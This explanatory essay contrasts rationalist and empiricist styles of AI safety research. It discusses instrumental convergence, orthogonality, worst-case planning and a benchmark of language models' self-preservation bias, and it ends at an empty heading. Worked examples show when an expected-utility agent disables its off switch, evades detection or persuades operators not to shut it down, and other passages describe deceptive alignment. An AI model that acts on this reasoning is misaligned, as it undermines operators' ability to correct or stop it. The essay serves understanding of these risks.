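# The rationalist style of AI safety research: predicting from definitions, planning for the worst case, and clarifying concepts first

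## What the rationalist style is and how it differs from the experimental one

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, and researchers disagree about how to learn about such systems in advance. Those who follow the rationalist style reason from general principles about what an agent is, what having a goal involves, and what pursuing any goal competently requires. Those who follow the empiricist style run experiments on current AI systems and extend the findings to later ones.

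One question shows the difference. Would an AI resist if its operators tried to switch it off?

A researcher in the rationalist style can begin without examining an AI. A system can usually achieve more of its goal while it is running, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, applied the same reasoning to resources in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014). Nearly every goal is easier to meet with more resources, so by default a superintelligent agent would have an incentive to take the resources that humanity is using and to deceive people whose interests conflict with its goal. The argument does not depend on how engineers would build the agent.

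An empiricist looks for something to measure. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 scenarios in which a newer system scores slightly better than the one in service, by at most 5 percentage points on average. They gave each scenario to a language model twice, once with the model playing the system facing replacement and once with it playing the proposed replacement. The scores were the same in both prompts, so a model that decides based on the scores should make the same recommendation both times. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system and installing the new one when it played the new one.

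Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and general ability did not explain the differences. Longer reasoning before the answer lowered the rate. For example, the rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open model, fell from about 70% on its lowest reasoning setting to 38% on its highest.

The experiment only partly tests the argument. The argument gives no rates, and nobody reasoning from it alone would have expected such a wide spread. The experiment covers chatbots giving advice in an invented case, and a model could score high without any tendency to keep itself running if it argued for whichever side the prompt assigned it.

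### The basic vocabulary

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The problem arises partly because developers train a modern system instead of writing its behavior line by line. The system they train is a neural network, a large mathematical function with up to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For each batch of examples, software works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

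new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeats this step many times. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the slopes from a random sample of the data at each step. Developers choose the data, the loss and the shape of the network, but not the weights, and they only partly understand what the finished weights do.

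Reinforcement learning is training by reward. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* defines it broadly, as an agent interacting with an environment and receiving some sort of reward signal. A program learning chess might get a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Companies train language models similarly, by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check.

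"Agent" here means, roughly, a system that acts to bring about some outcomes over others. Researchers dispute any definition more precise than that.

The rationalist style takes much of its remaining vocabulary from decision theory, the study of rational choice. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent can score each action by its expected utility, which is the utility of every outcome the action might have, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added up:

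EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a delivery robot maximizes expected utility and assigns a utility of 10 to an on-time parcel, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. A shortcut delivers the parcel on time with probability 0.7 and loses it with probability 0.3, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The main road is equally likely to deliver it on time or late, so its expected utility is also 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and the robot is indifferent between the two routes. If the shortcut's chance of losing the parcel rises at all, the robot takes the main road.

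A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human performance in practically every field. Arguments about superintelligence often assume that it maximizes expected utility. But gradient descent produces a network's weights, which contain no labelled utility function. One of the main disputes between the two styles is whether a trained network will come to act as if it had one.

### Where the names come from

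The names "rationalist" and "empiricist" follow Tom McGrath's January 2024 essay "Safety as a Scientific Pursuit". McGrath had recently left Google DeepMind, where he worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He wrote the essay to explain why theoretical AI safety did not excite him and why he would rather the field relied on experiments.

McGrath's *Research projects I'm interested in*, a list that began as an appendix to the essay, shows his idea of a good experiment. Several times he starts from a worry about future AI and looks for a small system in which to test it. One worry is that networks will learn to hide information from the tools researchers use to inspect them. McGrath proposes building a simple inspection tool into a network's training and watching whether the network's internal representations change to evade it. He expects that they would,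 but that the network would then take substantially longer to train or perform substantially worse on new cases.

Another of his projects concerns progress beyond human level. It would train a program on board games played by people below a certain rating and plot its playing strength against computing power. When the program reached that rating, the project would switch to training by search and see whether the curve bends. McGrath notes that this leaves out AI that improves itself, which many rationalist-style arguments are about.

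The names come from an old dispute in the theory of knowledge, but they fit only loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a rationalist in the traditional sense holds that some of our knowledge or some of our concepts are innate. The argument about shutdown doesn't depend on that claim. Like philosophical rationalism, though, it relies on a priori reasoning, which does not rest on new observations for its justification.

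Most empiricist philosophers also accept a priori knowledge, as long as it concerns only how our concepts relate to one another. They disagree with rationalists about whether we can know substantive claims about the external world a priori. The same distinction applies to the question about shutdown. By definition, an expected utility maximizer will avoid shutdown whenever shutdown lowers its expected utility. But the definition cannot establish that some future AI will be an expected utility maximizer with such a utility function, because that is a claim about the world.

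The encyclopedia adds that a person can be a rationalist in mathematics and an empiricist in physics without contradiction, and that careless use of the two labels can hinder understanding. This caution applies here because "rationalist" has a second meaning in AI safety.

### The rationalist community, and its objection

The rationalist community grew up around blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky also founded MIRI, and the community overlaps heavily with AI safety. Its members study how to form true beliefs and act effectively, with much attention to probability theory and cognitive bias. Nothing in that program ranks reasoning above observation, and *Rationalist*, a page on LessWrong's old wiki, states that "rationalists are actually empiricists". Researchers can belong to the community and spend all day running experiments, or work entirely from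 definitions without any connection to it.

Many in the community therefore object when critics call their work on AI non-empirical. Yudkowsky goes further in his 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, in which the spokesman for a pyramid scheme points out that every past investor who withdrew received 144% of the original stake after two years. The spokesman calls it purely empirical to expect the same for the next investors, and mere theory to expect anything else. Yudkowsky's stand-in replies that nobody has observed the future payments, so any prediction about them depends on a theory, whether that the fund's manager is honest or that he is a fraud.

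This seems right, so the contrast can't simply be that one side has data and the other has theories. But the two styles can still differ in how much observation supports their theories. People know a great deal about fraud because they have seen so much of it, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence.

An earlier exchange is closer to the real disagreement. Another researcher suggested that the difficulty of various alignment problems "just seems like an empirical question". Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he mainly worried about whether anyone could test their difference of opinion "before the mission-critical stage". On that view, evidence matters a great deal but may come too late.

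### Two other ways to draw the line

Two years before McGrath's essay, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) described much the same divide in *More Is Different for AI*, calling the two sides the Engineering approach and the Philosophy approach. People who take the Engineering approach work from existing or past systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now and likely to grow. People who take the Philosophy approach think about very advanced systems in the limit, and they will use thought experiments that make no sense for current ones. Steinhardt's example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

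The two camps often worry about the same problem for different reasons. Both think misaligned objectives are an important problem that will probably get worse. Engineers point to cases such as Facebook's recommender system, while the philosophical camp relies on conceptual arguments like those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and is more confident that the danger could be existential. Both also care about how systems behave in situations unlike those they were trained on. But someone in the philosophical camp may expect more data to fix a self-driving car's mistakes, and worry instead about tasks for which humans could not supply training data even in principle.

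Steinhardt's division is broader than McGrath's because it covers which problems people choose as well as how they reach conclusions. The two don't always go together. For example, the UK AI Security Institute is seeking theoretical work on a training method in everyday use. Its Alignment Project lists research questions about which solutions stochastic gradient descent tends to favor.

When a reader shared McGrath's essay on LessWrong, the accompanying post offered "deductive" and "inductive" as better names. Deductive work derives conclusions from premises, and inductive work generalizes from cases. McGrath liked the pair and replied that he would probably have used it had he thought of it. The post then crossed it with a separate question, whether AI will change continuously or in sharp jumps:

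| | Expects continuous change | Expects discontinuous change |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman, Open Philanthropy | Eliezer Yudkowsky, most of MIRI |
| Inductive | Most of machine learning | Unsure; perhaps Stephen Jay Gould, physicists |

Christiano and Shulman are researchers who have written at length about AI risk, and Open Philanthropy has been a large funder of work on it. Gould was a biologist who believed that evolution moves in bursts.

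Jan Kulveit explained the horizontal axis in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). A continuous change can be very steep, but it still passes through systems in between, such as an AI that tries to deceive people and is bad at it. This matters to Kulveit because researchers can learn from those systems, which a true jump would skip. A commenter objected that a continuous rise from a preschooler's level to superintelligence within 24 hours would be no different from a jump in practice. Kulveit answered that developers with good oversight could still stop partway.

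The table is mainly useful for showing that deductive reasoning does not commit anyone to a jump. It is a rough sketch, and its four boxes make the methods look more separate than they are. *Trans Humeanism*, another LessWrong post, tentatively places methods on a scale instead. Evaluations, which test what a model does, are at the purely inductive end. Next is interpretability that analyzes the inner parts of trained networks, which is mostly inductive with some deductive support. Formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) and agent foundations (the mathematics and philosophy of ideal agents) are at the deductive end.

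### Who works in which style

People associate the rationalist style most with MIRI, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) credits with an influential role in the field's development. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, also does theoretical work, and tests a proposed safety method by looking for any plausible story in which it fails. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, now runs ARC, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

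AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lean toward experiment, unsurprisingly, since they have models to test. *On OpenAI’s Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a statement in which OpenAI describes balancing "the need for empirical understanding with the imperative to manage risk" through tests in controlled settings and limited releases.

The balance between the styles has shifted toward the experimental one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned their concerns into five technical problems for machine learning researchers. Work that builds and tests algorithms is abundant in the literature that *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews.

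Safety researchers still differ somewhat in background from other AI experts. In a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the safety researchers knew more about AI safety concepts and slightly less about empirical machine learning than the other experts. They made up only 9% of the sample, about ten people, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

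The rationalist style includes at least three habits: predicting how AI will behave from the meaning of words like "agent" and "goal", planning for the worst case, and deconfusion, which means clearing up muddled concepts before building on them. A researcher can have one of these habits without the others, though critics and defenders tend to treat them as a single package.

Steinhardt accepts much of the case for prediction. He argues that thought experiments deserve significant weight, and that some important failures won't appear in any existing system and may arrive too fast for anyone to wait for them. But his biggest disagreement with the philosophical camp is that he thinks well-chosen experiments on current systems can teach us a lot about future ones. Christiano and ARC plan for the worst case, though Christiano expects fairly continuous progress. These positions are compatible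 because a person can insist on a plan that works in every plausible scenario while thinking most of the bad scenarios are unlikely.

Clarifying concepts is useful to experimenters as well. Migliarini and colleagues had to define self-preservation before they could count anything. They defined it as "the tendency of an agent to resist shutdown or modification", even against its assigned objective, and added that "self" meant only the system's role in a given context and implied no consciousness. Running the same test on more models would not settle whether a chatbot that argues for its assigned side meets that definition, because that is a conceptual question.

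## The case for predicting AI behavior from definitions

People who predict the behavior of superintelligent systems from definitions argue that waiting to study a real one may leave no time to act on the findings. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry about machines in general in *Some moral and technical consequences of automation* (1960). He warned that people may not understand how a machine performs a task until long after it has finished, when their criticism no longer helps. He compared these people to a driver who reacts too late to keep his car from hitting a wall.

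MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that a "wait and see" policy on superintelligence would probably end in extinction, because AI develops quickly, nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and developers may get only one try.

To make early forecasts, the rationalist style relies on a second claim, that some facts about a future system follow from what it means to pursue a goal. The resulting forecasts are conditional, of the form "if a system has certain properties, it will tend to behave in a certain way." Whether any real system will have those properties is an empirical question.

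### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's list

The best-known early forecast of this kind came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show the same few tendencies. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he calls any system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whether it was built with neural networks or theorem provers.

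Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. A better algorithm would improve all its later games, so it has a reason to rewrite its own software. If its builders block access to the code, it has a reason to look for a way around the block. More energy, matter and computing time would also help it, even if they belonged to someone else. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

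Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He is describing defaults, and he thinks careful design could produce systems that behave well. He also allows exceptions. For example, a system might deliberately adopt a desire for revenge, even though acting on it would harm the system itself, and show this desire to its rivals to deter them from attacking. His case rests in part on a coherence argument that a self-improving system will turn itself into an expected utility maximizer to avoid needless losses.

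In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the more careful version that most later writers cite. He dislikes the word "drive" because most people file their tax returns without feeling any drive to do so. They file because not filing would interfere with many other things they want. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

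Each item applies only under certain conditions. Self-preservation matters to an agent whose goal extends into the future, but software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or whose rivals have already taken everything.

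Even an agent with a modest goal might keep gathering resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use resources to count them again and again. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but an expected utility maximizer would keep checking as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside.

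### One derivation in full

A small example with invented numbers shows how much such an argument assumes. An agent will complete its task with probability 0.9 if people leave it running. There is a 20% chance that they will switch it off first, leaving the task undone. The agent can leave the switch alone or disable it. A completed task has a utility of 1, and an uncompleted one has a utility of 0.

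EU(leave the switch alone) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72

EU(disable the switch) = 0.9

An expected utility maximizer disables its off switch. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike its operators to do this. The exact numbers don't affect which option it chooses, because any chance of being switched off lowers the expected utility of leaving the switch alone but not that of disabling it.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it rests on several premises:

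| Premise | Definition or claim? |
|---|---|
| Expected utility is each outcome's probability times its utility, added up | Definition |
| An expected utility maximizer picks the option with the highest score | Definition |
| This agent is an expected utility maximizer, or acts like one | Claim about a real system |
| Its goal concerns only whether it completes the task | Claim about a real system |
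| It knows about the switch and what the switch would do | Claim about a real system |
| It can disable the switch reliably and at no cost | Claim about a real system and its surroundings |

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents are maximizers and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". He points out that it leaves open what the goal is, since an agent can maximize the expectation of anything.

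The premise about knowledge is easy to overlook. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues, against Omohundro, that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the positions it searches. That's correct for ordinary chess programs. Stockfish, one of the strongest, looks for a reply to anything its opponent does on the board, but its search doesn't cover being switched off. Omohundro's conclusion may hold for his robot, which acts in the physical world and has a model of itself, but it doesn't carry over to every program that tries to win.

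Changing the last premise can reverse the result. Suppose disabling the switch takes time or parts that the task needs, which lowers the value of disabling it from 0.9 to 0.9 − c. That beats 0.72 only if c is below 0.18. Or suppose people sometimes catch the agent trying to disable the switch and shut it off for good. If they catch it a quarter of the time, disabling is worth 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and the agent should leave the switch alone. If the agent becomes more skilled and they catch it only a tenth of the time, disabling is worth 0.81 and is again the better choice, although the agent's goal hasn't changed. This is one reason people who reason this way are only partly reassured when a weak system behaves well.

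Including obedience in the agent's goal also reverses the result. If the agent loses 0.5 for tampering with the switch, disabling it is worth 0.4 and leaving it alone is still worth 0.72. But the designers must define tampering. If the agent can persuade its operators not to use the switch, and this cuts the chance that they use it from 20% to 5%, its expected utility rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so it has a reason to persuade them unless the penalty also covers persuasion.

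Rewarding the agent for being off has problems too. Let v be the utility it gets when people switch it off. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.72 + 0.2v, which exceeds 0.9 only if v is above 0.9. But an agent with v above 0.9 gets more from being off than from working, so it has a reason to provoke its operators into using the switch. If v is exactly 0.9, the agent is indifferent. Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction from its operators. The supporting material for Yudkowsky's latest book includes a page titled *Why corrigibility is hard and important (IABIED resources)*, and this example suggests where some of the difficulty comes from. But training need not work by adding a term to an explicit utility function, so the example doesn't rule out training a system that defers to people.

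Finally, the derivation assumes that nobody else will finish the task. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an agent that would yield to a stronger one with the same goal. Suppose the agent only wants the task done, no matter who does it, and its operators will replace it with a system that succeeds 95% of the time. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91, slightly more than disabling it. Migliarini and colleagues used scenarios like this, so a model that cared only about the quality of the work would have recommended the replacement.

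### Whether a more intelligent system would have better goals

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. This is his answer to the objection that no truly intelligent machine would hold on to a goal as pointless as endless chess, or harm people to pursue it. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and a machine could use that skill to pursue any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach.

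The answer depends partly on defining intelligence as skill at planning. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a system might plan superbly without understanding them. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examines four possible weaknesses, including moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. To use moral realism against Bostrom, a critic would have to show both that skill at planning brings moral insight and that this insight changes what the system does.

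In *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in three steps. First, superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as mathematical ideals that nobody could build and as physically possible machines. Second, if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very broad range of goals. Third, the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or through other machines.

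These are all claims about what is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page that sets out Yudkowsky's version, states that the thesis leaves open what researchers will want to build. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that any particular goal is easy to install. The post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people concerned about AI risk for sliding from "unfriendly AI is possible" to "unfriendly AI is likely", and sometimes to "unfriendly AI is certain". This criticism seems right when someone uses the thesis alone to argue that AI will be dangerous. The thesis removes one reason for expecting a superintelligence to be kind, but estimating the probability that it will be unfriendly also requires knowing what kinds of goals training tends to produce.

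### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares try to supply that missing part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarizes the argument in *Book Review*, mostly agrees with it but would say that everyone will probably die.

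Developers train AIs by rewarding success, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this tends to produce AIs that behave as if they want things, because "wanting is an effective strategy for doing". MIRI similarly says in *The Problem* that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior. By "goal-oriented" MIRI means only that an AI persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. An AI that finishes a large engineering project despite constant surprises would meet that definition, whatever is going on inside it.

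This step is close to true by definition, but it proves less than it may seem to. MIRI adds that a human in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. That follows only if the AI's goal gives no weight to the human's wishes, so an AI could be very persistent about its task and still stop when someone asks.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will want different things from what its developers intended. They compare training to natural selection, which selected humans for having descendants but produced creatures that like ice cream and use birth control. They expect a mature AI's preferences to be "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones, however developers train it.

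The argument then follows Omohundro and Bostrom. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers three unrealistic goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping a reward button pressed. An AI with any of these goals could use factories, whether to build computers, make diamonds, or produce walls and weapons to guard the button. It would also do better by staying in operation, although the supplement notes that a robot with no survival instinct might sacrifice itself more readily than a person would if that were the best way to get the job done. The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity over resources.

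Only parts of this argument come from definitions. What gradient descent puts into a network is an empirical question, and evolution is a single precedent that differs from training in many ways. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who work at the AI company Mechanize, call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) objects that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. The objection matters most for the step about preferences and less for the step about factories, which mainly requires correct reasoning about what various goals require.

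### Endpoints and routes

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish hard calls about the future from easy ones, and write that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints". They think it is relatively easy to predict that someone will eventually build a thing that the laws of physics allow, but hard to predict when. They put the fate of humanity after superintelligence among the easy calls, and predict disaster without saying when superintelligence will arrive or how the disaster would unfold.

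The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not predict the chess player Garry Kasparov's moves, because that would require playing as well as Kasparov, but he could predict that Kasparov would beat a weaker grandmaster. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, he doesn't know which turns the friend will take, but he knows they will end up at the airport. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the chess engine Stockfish instead of Kasparov in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*

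Endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which second it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion. Physicists can be this confident because they have tested the law of decay thoroughly. Yudkowsky also has grounds for his confidence about Kasparov, since he knows the rules of chess and what Kasparov wants, and Kasparov has a long record of winning.

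With a superintelligence, the forecaster has no track record to go on and, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, doesn't know the goal. They answer that the exact goal hardly matters, because nearly all goals lead to the same demand for resources. MIRI adds that not knowing the specifics doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as the holder of a lottery ticket doesn't have a 50% chance of winning. This is a reasonable reply, but the comparison with chess then adds no support, and the prediction about the endpoint is only as strong as the case for instrumental convergence and for expecting goals that give little weight to people.

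A forecast that covers only what happens after superintelligence arrives also can't be tested in time to correct it. A theory that predicts an endpoint usually predicts something earlier that people can check. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month, and other astronomers can look. Yudkowsky could check his belief about Kasparov over many games.

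Bostrom thinks people can predict only which means a superintelligence will pursue, not the specific actions it will take, since it might find plans that nobody has thought of. He expects this kind of prediction to work better as agents become more intelligent, because they will be more likely to recognize their reasons for pursuing those means. Designers can still use these predictions to learn which behavior to guard against before they build anything, but not to work out when or how a catastrophe would happen, or how probable it is.

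### Chains of premises

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. The derivations can't produce such a number, so it has to come from judgments about how likely each premise is to hold for real systems.

Tarsney says the argument from power-seeking to catastrophe needs three premises: agents tend to seek power by default, developers cannot be sure before deploying an agent that they have trained this tendency out, and a superhuman agent that sought power would be catastrophic for humanity. His paper defends part of the first premise, and he says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

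A person can find every step in such a chain convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because the probability that they all hold falls quickly as the chain gets longer. Suppose an argument has six premises, and someone gives each one a probability of 0.8, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. With 0.9 for each premise, it is about 0.53. Each premise would need a probability of about 0.98 for the overall probability to reach 0.9.

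This calculation can also mislead. Someone can make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, particularly if they forget to assume the earlier steps are true when judging the later ones. And 0.26 is only the probability that every step of this argument is true, so the conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

Defenders of the forecasts rely on that last point. If three independent arguments each have a probability of 0.26, the probability that at least one of them holds is 1 − 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74, or about 0.6. MIRI likewise says that many different pathways appear to converge on catastrophe. A superintelligence might use up the resources people need to live. It might remove people as potential rivals, since they could build a second superintelligence with other goals. Or its industry might produce so much waste and heat that the planet became uninhabitable.

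But these three pathways are not independent. In each of them, the AI pursues long-term goals, the goals give too little weight to human survival, and people cannot stop it. Suppose that these three shared premises and three further premises for each pathway all have a probability of 0.8. The shared premises all hold with probability 0.51. If they hold, at least one pathway occurs with probability 0.88, so the total probability is about 0.45. Adding more pathways of the same kind cannot raise the total above 0.51. To reach 0.9, MIRI would need the shared premises to have an average probability of about 0.97, even if one pathway were then certain to occur.

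## The case for planning against the worst case

Reasoning from definitions can show that a dangerous AI is possible, but not how probable it is. This is a serious gap in a forecast. It matters less to someone designing a safeguard that is supposed to work for any AI, because one possible failure is enough to show that the safeguard doesn't.

An agent that loses utility for disabling its off switch may still talk its operators out of using the switch. This possibility is enough to show that the penalty doesn't guarantee control, however rare such attempts would be. To judge whether the penalty will probably keep the system under control, a developer would also need to know how often a real system would try this, and nobody does.

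People who reason from definitions therefore tend to plan for the worst case. That explains where the habit comes from, but most engineers manage without worst-case guarantees, so anyone who recommends them for AI needs another reason.

### The security mindset

Computer security is one field where people routinely plan this way. LessWrong's page on the *security mindset* quotes Bruce Schneier, an expert in the field, who wrote that good security professionals can't walk into a store without noticing how they might shoplift. He gives the example of SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. His first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

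Yudkowsky brought the idea to AI safety in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a computer security professional. A programmer with ordinary paranoia defends against the attacks they can think of, for instance by encrypting the file that holds users' passwords. A programmer with a security mindset wants a reason to believe that even attacks nobody has thought of yet will fail. Instead of storing the passwords, that programmer would keep only scrambled versions, which can be used to check a password but are practically impossible to turn back into one.

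Planning against the worst case suits computer security because hackers deliberately look for weaknesses. Whether it suits AI safety depends partly on whether anything is looking for weaknesses there too.

### Reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks people confuse several different reasons for assuming the worst. His *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) separates them. Some are reasons to believe that things will go badly, while others are reasons to work on the bad cases even if one doesn't expect them.

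The clearest reason to expect the worst is that something is searching for it. Suppose that one plan in a million is catastrophic. Someone who picks a plan at random is almost certainly safe:

P(a random plan is safe) = 1 − 0.000001 = 0.999999

Now suppose an AI examines ten million such plans and prefers the catastrophic ones. It needs only one:

P(at least one of ten million is catastrophic) = 1 − 0.999999^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

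So an AI can be dangerous even if only a tiny share of its possible actions would be disastrous. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking the proposals of an AI that wants to harm them, and expects the AI to come up with something they miss. Blocking most of the bad plans may not help much. If developers remove 99 of every 100 catastrophic plans, the search over ten million has only about a 0.1 probability of finding one, but a search over a billion is again almost certain to succeed.

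The calculation assumes that the AI can recognize a catastrophic plan and prefers it. Someone who finds the danger far-fetched can therefore deny that anything is selecting for bad plans, or argue that such plans don't exist or are too hard to find, but it isn't enough to say that they are unusual.

Training is different, and Shlegeris says he had been getting this wrong until the day before he wrote the post. Stochastic gradient descent doesn't search for models that will harm people. Suppose that one in a million of the models that training might produce is harmful and would pass every check. A company that trains ten models then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful one. The risk depends on how common such models are, not just on whether they exist, because a model that nobody trains can't do anything.

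This affects which safeguards are worth having. A change to training that makes harmful models ten times rarer cuts the risk of getting one by 90%. But a filter that blocks 90% of a harmful and very capable model's bad plans may achieve almost nothing, because the model could use one of the plans that the filter doesn't block.

Training could often produce harmful models even though it doesn't aim to. Shlegeris cites a claim by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that "there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment". Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Such a model could have a low loss, in which case gradient descent would not select against it. This is Shlegeris's second reason for pessimism, that most of the possible options may be bad. It resembles the argument that most possible goals lead to seeking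 power, and people can dispute it only by arguing about what the possible options are.

Another reason he gives for expecting things to go badly, which he credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans in general.

The remaining reasons concern where to direct effort. The cryptographers who invented public-key encryption asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They didn't believe someone was always listening, but a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is, and the reverse is not true. Similarly, AI safety researchers sometimes assume they will have no tools for inspecting a network, because they want a method that doesn't depend on such tools. This is sensible as long as the pessimistic assumption doesn't make the problem impossible.

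Effort may also go further in some cases than in others. Shlegeris supposes that the probability of success, p, is a logistic function of how far progress in alignment, x, exceeds the difficulty of the problem, d:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − d))

gain in p from a little more progress ∝ p × (1 − p)

At even odds, the gain is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If success is 99% likely or only 1% likely, the gain is proportional to 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The same work therefore does about 25 times as much good at even odds as at either extreme.

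Someone who expects AI to go well should therefore often prepare for it to be harder than expected. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard, with a 50% chance of success, and a 90% chance that it is easy, with a 99% chance of success. Work that helps only in the hard case has a value of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, while work that helps only in the easy case has a value of 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.009. Work on the hard case is the better choice unless the probability of that case is below about 4%.

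This argument recommends planning for the middle of the curve rather than the worst case, so someone who thinks failure is 99% likely should work on cases that are better than they expect. Shlegeris finds the same point in Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, a security expert won't help a careless project make small improvements because she thinks the project will almost certainly fail anyway.

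Finally, many small risks can add up to a large one. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join an AI's data labelers and poison its training data. But he guesses that there are about 100 scenarios as plausible as that one. If each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10%. That is a good reason for some people to work through the list, even if no particular scenario on it is likely.

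### Christiano's method

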